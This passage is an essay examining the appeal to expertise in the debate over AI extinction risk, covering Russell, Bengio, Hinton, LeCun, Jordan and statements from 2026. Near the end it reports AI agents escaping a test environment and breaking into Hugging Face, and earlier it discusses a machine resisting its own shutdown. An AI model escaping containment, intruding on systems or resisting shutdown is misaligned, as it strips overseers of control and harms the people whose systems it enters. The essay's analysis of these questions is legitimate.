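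All this applies equally to researchers who feel sure that disaster is coming, and Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. However, their conditions concern intuition. A researcher who gives reasons is not asking anyone to trust a hunch, and a tested theory can make up for missing experience, as it does when astronomers predict the next century's eclipses.

### What technical knowledge is good for

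A defender of the objection can still make a strong case, because people who build a technology often know which stories about it cannot happen. When the economist Scott Sumner wrote about AI risk on the blog Econlib in March 2017, one commenter imagined an AI that was told to make the electric grid efficient and launched nuclear missiles, because a grid is most efficient when nobody uses it. Another replied that security engineers routinely give software a list of permitted actions and block everything else. That reply is a good reason to worry less about the software of 2017, but it is less reassuring about a machine clever enough to get around the list.

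A reader signing as Gordon compared Hawking, Musk, Gates and Bostrom with the computer experts who had warned about Y2K, the fault in programs that stored years as two digits. He wrote that those experts knew more than the public, but that the people who had written date code were mostly unworried and nobody heard from them. He gave no evidence for this, and New Year 2000 passed uneventfully after years of expensive repairs. Still, moderate knowledge of a technology can plausibly make people more anxious than either ignorance or mastery. Gordon also said he would be concerned if people working in AI were, so his version of the objection depends on whether premise 1 is true.

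Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) gives a more general form of this complaint. An epistemic trespasser is an expert in one field who judges questions in another without the necessary evidence or skills. The chemist Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds, but medical researchers later found no such effects. Trespassers may defend themselves by saying that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that evidence from their own field settles the matter, or that their skills transfer. Ballantyne thinks they can rarely justify any of these claims.

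When Russell defends Musk, Hawking and Gates as men familiar with "scientific and technological reasoning", he in effect claims that their skills transfer. Some skills do transfer, as in a 1941 experiment Ballantyne describes, in which boys in Cincinnati fired BB guns at an underwater target. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it than boys who had not. But those boys were applying one principle to nearly the same task, and cosmology and machine learning have much less in common. Ballantyne adds that people who fail to transfer a skill often believe they have succeeded.

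His argument also poses a problem for AI researchers. Many questions are "hybridized", meaning that a reliable answer requires evidence or skills from several fields. Explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs, for example, requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether superintelligence would endanger humanity is surely another such question. It depends on machine learning, but also on computer security, economics, politics and the theory of rational choice. A machine-learning researcher who confidently says there is no danger is trespassing on most of those fields.

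Ballantyne does not object to people *investigating* questions outside their field, and he lets experts make conditional claims of the form "if another field establishes this, then that follows". Russell's argument about faulty objectives is largely conditional in this way, since it starts by supposing that engineers have built a superintelligent machine. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassers can defend themselves more often than most philosophers have recognised, but only if they know when and to whom to defer. On that view, Gates may argue for concern if he takes researchers' objections very seriously.

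### Whether the objection is ad hominem

Russell's charge that the objection is "really an ad hominem argument" is fair when the worried person has offered an argument, but not when they have offered little besides their opinion. Gates offered little more than that in his remark on Reddit, so the main reason to believe him was that he was Bill Gates, and Sofge was entitled to ask what he knew about AI. Bostrom, by contrast, had published a book-length argument the year before. Critics can examine that argument directly without asking who wrote it, and pointing out that its author is a philosopher does not answer it.

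Even a fair attack on a speaker's competence is not enough to support the objection, because it doesn't show that the speaker's claim is false. Walton uses the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between a *rebutter*, a reason to think a claim false, and an *undercutter*, which only removes a reason to think it true. If something looks red and you then notice a red lamp shining on it, you can no longer conclude from its appearance that it is red, though it may be. Gates's lack of experience in AI research is likewise an undercutter. A listener who discounts his opinion is back where she was before he spoke, with no new reason to think AI is safe. She would need a reassuring argument, or reassuring testimony from people in a position to know.

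Testimony and argument overlap somewhat, because laypeople must usually take some steps of an argument on trust. Goldman calls statements *esoteric* if only specialists can check them and *exoteric* if anyone can. Russell's argument contains both kinds. Anyone can test the claim that people are unable to write down everything they care about by trying to do it. Checking whether a machine with a fixed objective would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown takes some thought but no experiments. Whether engineers can build a superintelligent machine, and whether it would pursue an objective as single-mindedly as Russell supposes, are esoteric questions, and a layperson may reasonably ask who knows the answers. The charge is therefore fair against people who cite their credentials to avoid discussing faulty objectives, but not against people who cite them in a dispute about what engineers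 can build.

### Russell's own authorities

In his reply, Russell names Turing, Good, Wiener and Minsky, who are also authorities, but doesn't give their reasons. They do very well on Walton's expertise question but fail the consistency question, as Sofge's interviewees do. None of them had feedback on superintelligent machines either.

Russell's witnesses are also not all independent. Good had worked with Turing. Hawking had written about the subject with Russell. In April 2014 they and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published a review of the film *Transcendence* in the Huffington Post, which included a sentence from an earlier talk by Russell about superintelligent AI as the biggest event in human history. Hawking may well have reached his view alone, but he and Russell probably don't count as two separate witnesses.

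The list refutes premise 3 as stated but does little else. It supports the claim that superintelligence is dangerous as weakly as Sofge's four interviews supported the claim that it is safe. Russell may have meant only to refute the premise.

He handles Andrew Ng's argument better. Ng had compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Russell grants that the views of a leading expert on machine learning "carry some weight". He then argues that the comparison is false because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas researchers are already spending huge resources on making AI more capable.

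### Moonshine and black holes

Russell's favourite example of an expert's mistake comes from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most distinguished nuclear physicist of the day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read the report in the *Times*, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons released by one atom set off the next.

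The story shows that a great expert can call something impossible and be wrong by the following day. Russell uses it to answer the 2016 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project, which said that superhuman robots were probably not "even possible", and it is a good answer. But Russell's claim that the problem was "essentially solved" within 24 hours is too strong, because Szilard had an idea but no material that would make it work. Chemists in Berlin didn't discover uranium fission until 1938, and the first reactor ran in 1942.

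Szilard was also a physicist, so the story shows one expert correcting another and gives little support to Musk or Gates. Russell also chose it because the expert was wrong. Sumner adds the case of David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, who had assumed that experimenters would never manipulate single atoms, as they now routinely do. Such stories are memorable, but nobody collects the ones in which physicists called perpetual motion impossible and were right. To find out how often experts' denials are wrong, someone would have to collect denials regardless of how they turned out.

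Even if experts were often wrong about what is feasible, that would not show that they misjudge safety. Rutherford's mistake was to deny that anyone could get useful power from the atom, which is different from assuring people that atomic power would be safe.

Russell addresses safety more directly in a passing reply to an AI researcher, whom he does not name. The researcher had argued that we don't worry about black holes materialising near the Earth, so we shouldn't worry about superintelligent AI either. Russell answers that if most physicists on Earth were working to make such black holes, we would ask them "if it was safe". This concedes something to the objection, since the people he would ask are the builders. But we would expect them to give us a calculation that other physicists could check, not just tell us they weren't worried.

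One of Sumner's readers gives an example from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with the physicist Arthur Compton. By that account, Compton and Robert Oppenheimer agreed to stop work on the atomic bomb if calculations put the chance that it would vaporise the Earth above three in a million, and the result was just below that. The story is second-hand and the figure is suspiciously precise. Still, physicists could attempt the calculation because they had a tested theory of nuclear reactions, which they could apply to an explosion nobody had seen. AI researchers, whether or not they are worried, have no comparable theory of superintelligent machines.

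### What a layperson may infer from divided experts

Sumner, who said he might know "absolutely nothing about AI", based his concern on the disagreement among experts. He wrote that economists are split over the minimum wage because they don't know enough to say who is right, and that if experts are split over an existential threat for the same reason, "then I'm very worried".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this further in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio warn of the dangers of superintelligence and LeCun dismisses them. They argue that experts in a mature field do not disagree in this way about a machine. A field's immaturity is usually reassuring. Physicists who were still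 arguing about the basic properties of matter, for example, were nowhere near building a bomb. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies can make ever more capable systems without understanding how they work.

That is a good argument against complacency, but it does not establish that the risk is high, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. Experts might be just as divided over a remote danger that nobody had data on. Sumner's own rule is less sensible. He says he won't be reassured until Hawking, Musk, Gates, Bostrom and the other worried experts are, which means that any one of them staying worried would be enough to keep him worried.

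Disagreement among experts makes it hard to justify ignoring the risk. Suppose a layperson gives 80% of her trust to calm experts, who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, and 20% to worried ones, who put it at 10%. Her own estimate is then 0.8 × 0.1% plus 0.2 × 10%, or about 2.1%, roughly twenty times the calm experts' figure. To get back to about 0.1%, she would have to give the worried experts almost no trust. But the same calculation would make her fear any disaster that a sufficiently confident crank predicted, so the worried experts must first give her good reason to trust them that much.

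Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers to weigh the arguments for themselves, which is sound advice for the exoteric steps, those a layperson can assess. For the other steps, Goldman suggests watching how the experts respond to each other. If one keeps answering the other's points and the other never does the same, the first probably knows more, though a polished debater can create the same impression. This test somewhat favours Russell, because the reassurances that Naam collected from Etzioni and Ng did not address the problem of faulty objectives. But the test works best when both sides take part in the debate. In *Human Compatible*, Russell chooses the objections, starts with several that he calls "instantly regrettable", and always has the last word.

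## How the argument has been used, and how the sides changed

Answering a warning about AI with "we're the experts" shifts the burden of proof. Both sides owed reasons for their view of whether a machine with a faulty objective would be dangerous, but now the critic must establish a right to speak and the expert need not prove anything. People often accept this shift, and sensibly. A bridge engineer should not have to explain statics to every nervous commuter, though the engineer could do so if a commuter insisted.

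People warning about AI risk also had to meet a higher standard over time. In a 2015 post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander wrote that when he became interested in the subject around 2007, most people told him to come back when anyone believed in it "besides random Internet crackpots". After Gates, Hawking, Musk and hundreds of academics and investors said they were concerned, he wrote, the objection became that the believers were "never real experts in the field".

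Alexander describes this as moving the goalposts, but he is condensing many people's reactions over eight years, and the people who asked for experts in 2015 may not be the ones who laughed in 2007. It is also reasonable to ask for better authorities when the first ones are weak. The second answer also had some basis. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) recounts that a 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion and reported "overall skepticism" about it and about large-scale loss of control. The demand for experts is unfair only if no expert could satisfy it, and that was hard to test until more eminent experts came forward.

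### The Luddite accusation

Russell describes a related tactic, calling the critics Luddites. In 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". Russell again appeals to eminent names in his reply, saying it is an odd definition of "Luddite" that includes Turing, Wiener, Minsky, Musk and Gates, all major contributors to technology.

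Russell's comparison with nuclear engineers is better, because it concerns what the critics want. An engineer who points out that a fission reaction needs control is not against nuclear power. She may even do the most to protect it, since Russell notes that after Chernobyl the world commissioned new plants at about a tenth of the earlier rate.

The comparison fits Russell, who wants engineers to build AI differently, but not every later critic. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and an engineer who wanted every reactor shut would be against nuclear power, rightly or wrongly. Even so, "Luddite" is a poor word for ignorance. Etzioni put fears of new technology down to ignorance, but the Luddites were skilled weavers protesting against machines that replaced their labour, and they had a good idea of what the looms would do to their livelihoods.

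### Tribalism or habit

Russell attributes the Luddite accusation to "tribalism", his word for defending one's camp in a technology debate instead of weighing the arguments. He thinks the debates over nuclear power, genetically modified organisms and fossil fuels all became tribal. He blames supporters of a technology for concealing its risks and opponents for insisting that nobody can solve its problems. In 2016 advisers to David Cameron, then the British prime minister, told Russell they feared the AI debate would go the same way.

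He says that a member of the pro-technology camp who is "too honest about a problem" looks like a traitor, and that this camp usually contains most of the people able to solve the problem. If that is true of AI, researchers' public calm is weak evidence of what they think. Alexander quotes Russell as finding that senior people who had never voiced any concern were "privately thinking" that the field had to take the issue very seriously. Russell is the only source for these private conversations, and nobody can check them.

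Bengio described some of the pressure in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, a short companion to Sofge's article from March 2015. He said people in his field worried about "the fear-mongering that is happening", which could turn away investors and students and lead "crazy people" who believed the claims to attack researchers. Those are understandable reasons to want the talk to stop, and they would apply even if the claims were true.

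In *Facing ai extinction*, a magazine comment piece from April 2023, the AI researcher David Krueger gives a less combative explanation. He thinks the main reasons for his colleagues' dismissiveness are "cultural and historical". By 2012 the field had disappointed its backers several times, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and worked on specific tasks such as autonomous driving. When outsiders brought the question back, researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant, though in Krueger's experience the researchers often did not know the arguments either. Field's results give this some support, since most of the sample had at best heard of instrumental convergence.

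Krueger also admits he once assumed researchers "must have good reasons" not to worry about extinction. If many of his colleagues assumed the same of each other, the field could have looked calm even though hardly anyone had examined the question.

Tribalism and habit may both have influenced researchers. Tribal researchers should become more resistant as the warnings get louder, whereas those who have merely stopped asking what happens if they succeed should start asking again when success looks close. Bengio and Hinton started asking again, which favours Krueger's explanation. LeCun has not changed his mind, but he may simply find the arguments unconvincing.

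### Explaining opponents by their motives

Neither explanation shows that the calm researchers were wrong. Russell accused his opponents of an ad hominem argument, so he has to be careful when he speculates about their motives, and he mostly is. When he discusses the Stanford report that called superhuman robots probably impossible, he first objects that it gives "no arguments or evidence whatever". Only then does he suggest tribalism and a natural wish to be rid of an uncomfortable prospect. His objection does not depend on this guess about motives, which would be ad hominem if he offered it instead of an objection.

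Motives can also be a legitimate reason to discount a claim that someone makes without evidence. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who considers the risk serious, compares AI developers with the tobacco companies that for years assured the public that cigarettes were safe. But he goes further and files "Majority of AI Researchers is not Worried" under "biased objections", as though bias were enough to refute it. He also defines "AI risk skeptics" as people who doubt the scientific consensus of "the AI Safety community". Many people join that community because they already think the risk is real, so its consensus proves little. He concedes that sceptics about future superintelligence have a stronger case than people who deny the risks of existing systems.

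### Bengio and Hinton change their minds

In January 2016 Bengio was still reassuring. When Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, asked him about the idea that an AI could improve itself and become difficult to control, he replied, "It's not how AI is built these days." He said machines improved "very, very slowly, and in very specialized ways", and joked that the field should be called "artificial stupidity". He agreed that people should discuss the eventual consequences, but for the foreseeable future he worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

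In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner, left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but LeCun did not.

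Bengio's answer in 2016 was a fair description of the machines of the time, but it was a reason for calm only while machines stayed like that. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says these companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Automating AI research would be a version of the self-improvement Knight had asked about. A reader who remembered only that Bengio wasn't worried would have kept his conclusion long after the reason for it had gone, which is a general danger in quoting experts' moods without their arguments.

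The two conversions are better evidence than most of the names on Alexander's list. Several people on it had expected superintelligence for years, whereas Bengio had spoken publicly on the other side, and both men were warning against the results of their own life's work. Something must have persuaded them, but an outsider can't tell from a change of mind whether the argument behind it was good. The two men are also long-standing collaborators, so their judgments are not fully independent.

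Like Alexander's list, the statement can't show how many researchers agreed. It also gives no reasons and no probability.

### When the worried side cites experts

Advocates of caution soon used the 2023 statement as Sofge had used his interviews. *The Problem* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organisation where Yudkowsky and Soares work, reports the view of MIRI's own scientists that smarter-than-human AI built this decade would lead to "an unprecedented catastrophe". It then cites the statement as "widely endorsed by senior researchers in the field". Senior researchers did endorse the statement, but it is a much weaker claim than MIRI's. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 5% could sincerely sign it and still think MIRI badly mistaken.

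Alexander had done something similar with Russell. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* calls *Human Compatible* "a crystallized proof" that top scientists think AI safety is worth writing books about. He thinks it serves this purpose better than Bostrom's *Superintelligence* because Russell is "a more domain-relevant expert", and he imagines his mother nodding along because a famous professor wrote it. He does say openly that he is describing the book's value as an "artifact", and he discusses its arguments separately. The book was a good answer to people who said that no serious scientist was worried.

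### Why sceptics would not defer

Sceptics now needed reasons not to trust the experts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that expertise in machine learning doesn't make someone good at forecasting or social science, and they have a point. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years, or perhaps ten, but five years later hospitals still needed many radiologists.

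But this reply damages the original objection just as much. Yampolskiy had used the same point against researchers who were not worried about AI risk, observing that an expert on cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put emergency exits. A sceptic who rejects Hinton's authority on these grounds cannot also ask the public to rely on LeCun's. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, premise 2 is false, and both sides have to argue for their positions instead of relying on their expertise.

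Another complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make it at length in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema* by one Google executive and three researchers at Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. They say governments pass only so many laws a year, so time spent on rogue superintelligence leaves less for surveillance, disinformation or workers. Rules can also conflict, since restricting the release of AI models might prevent a dangerous one from spreading but make it harder to break up monopolies.

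Russell would call this deflection if it were all they said, but they also argue that the risk is small. In their view, AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent machine would have reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, which would take a long time to build and provide "natural checkpoints" at which people could step in. They object only to ranking existential risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, not to research on it.

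The point about conflicting rules is good, and legislators should consider it case by case. The claim about distraction is harder to assess, because the fact that attention is finite doesn't show that worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another. The checkpoints are reassuring only if someone can act at them, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the frontier deliberately.

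Richards and colleagues also revive an implicit version of "We're the experts". They suspect that most AI researchers would not want to stop all AI research, and infer that these researchers must regard extinction as a remote risk. But Krueger writes that many people might deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of killing everyone. People's willingness to continue their work is therefore a poor measure of how safe they think it is.

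### The warnings of 2026, and who gains from them

Russell's own warning had become blunter by June 2026, when a German news report, *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026), reported him as saying that humanity was losing control of the technology. An Air Mail profile described him as having said such things since the 1990s while "no one much listened". That description is a little generous, since his 1995 textbook reached no firm conclusion.

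Far more of his colleagues now agreed in public. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that the July statement had 1,134 signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. It later had 1,171. In October, according to Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, and responded to an attack on his predictions from Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang. On 24 November, CBS News ran the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

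On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan in which laboratories would agree on a series of capability thresholds and pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They also say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

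Company leaders can profit from talk of AI risk, because a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer and emeritus professor at Russell's university, described the calls for regulation as "theater" in an interview with the French newspaper *Libération* (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He thinks the companies want to look responsible, control how governments regulate them and have an excuse ready for shareholders when they miss a target.

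The proposal of 30 November is open to this suspicion. By Constantin's account, it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules, so OpenAI gave up little by making it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". But OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". Both sincere and cynical companies might well start with a vague proposal.

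Self-interest is a poor general explanation of the warnings, though. In 2021 Yampolskiy expected stock options to make people in the industry *deny* the risk, and a motive that can explain both denial and alarm doesn't explain much. Sceptics also disagree about whether fear sells. LeCun calls the warnings from Altman and from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Investors do not seem to have minded the warnings. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, remarks that Amodei had warned Anthropic's new shareholders, who bought into a company worth over $2 trillion. The argument also hardly applies to Hinton, who gave up his job at Google to speak out.

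### What is left of the objection

Nobody could write Sofge's article now, because too many of the experts it would need to present as calm have signed public warnings about AI. The nearest recent equivalent is Jordan's interview of 4 October 2026. It followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a young Anthropic researcher who had said publicly that AI might wipe out humanity within five years. Asked whether young researchers really shared this fear, Jordan said, "Not among researchers". He said the worried people at AI companies were about 25 and naive, and that many "aren't really engineers".

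This is premise 1 with a narrower definition of an expert, and it does not fit the facts well. Marcus (2026), who thinks Coxon's prediction is absurd, points out in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. The signatories of the July statement about the risk of losing control include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Jordan discounts Hinton partly because Hinton "has never created a company that offers real services for real people". In 2015, being a genuine expert meant being able to make AI systems work. If Hinton fails the new test, Alexander was right, at least in Jordan's case, to suspect that the standard would keep rising.

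Jordan also addresses Hinton's argument. In Jordan's summary, engineers can copy a digital brain many times and combine what the copies learn, so its abilities will grow explosively. Jordan says none of these steps is credible. That is too sweeping, because engineers already train copies of a model on different data and pool the results. He has better reason to doubt that this must lead to superintelligence.

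Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, appeals to expertise more carefully than Jordan does. He accepts Coxon as a credible source on what people inside the laboratories believe, but says some of Coxon's other claims are "out of his expertise". He also defends Coxon against attacks on his character.

LeCun insults his opponents but also gives technical reasons for his view. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He calls Amodei "deluded" and says that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push", which is ad hominem. LeCun himself has a company, AMI Labs. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, and that no all-powerful machine will appear suddenly because progress will be gradual (Park, 2026, in the South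 Korean outlet iNews24).

He also blamed leaky test environments for the incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", he told Forlini. He meant this as reassurance, but Russell's worry is about machines that do exactly what people ask. The two men disagree about whether engineers will reliably build something better before the machines become much more capable, and neither man's credentials can settle that.
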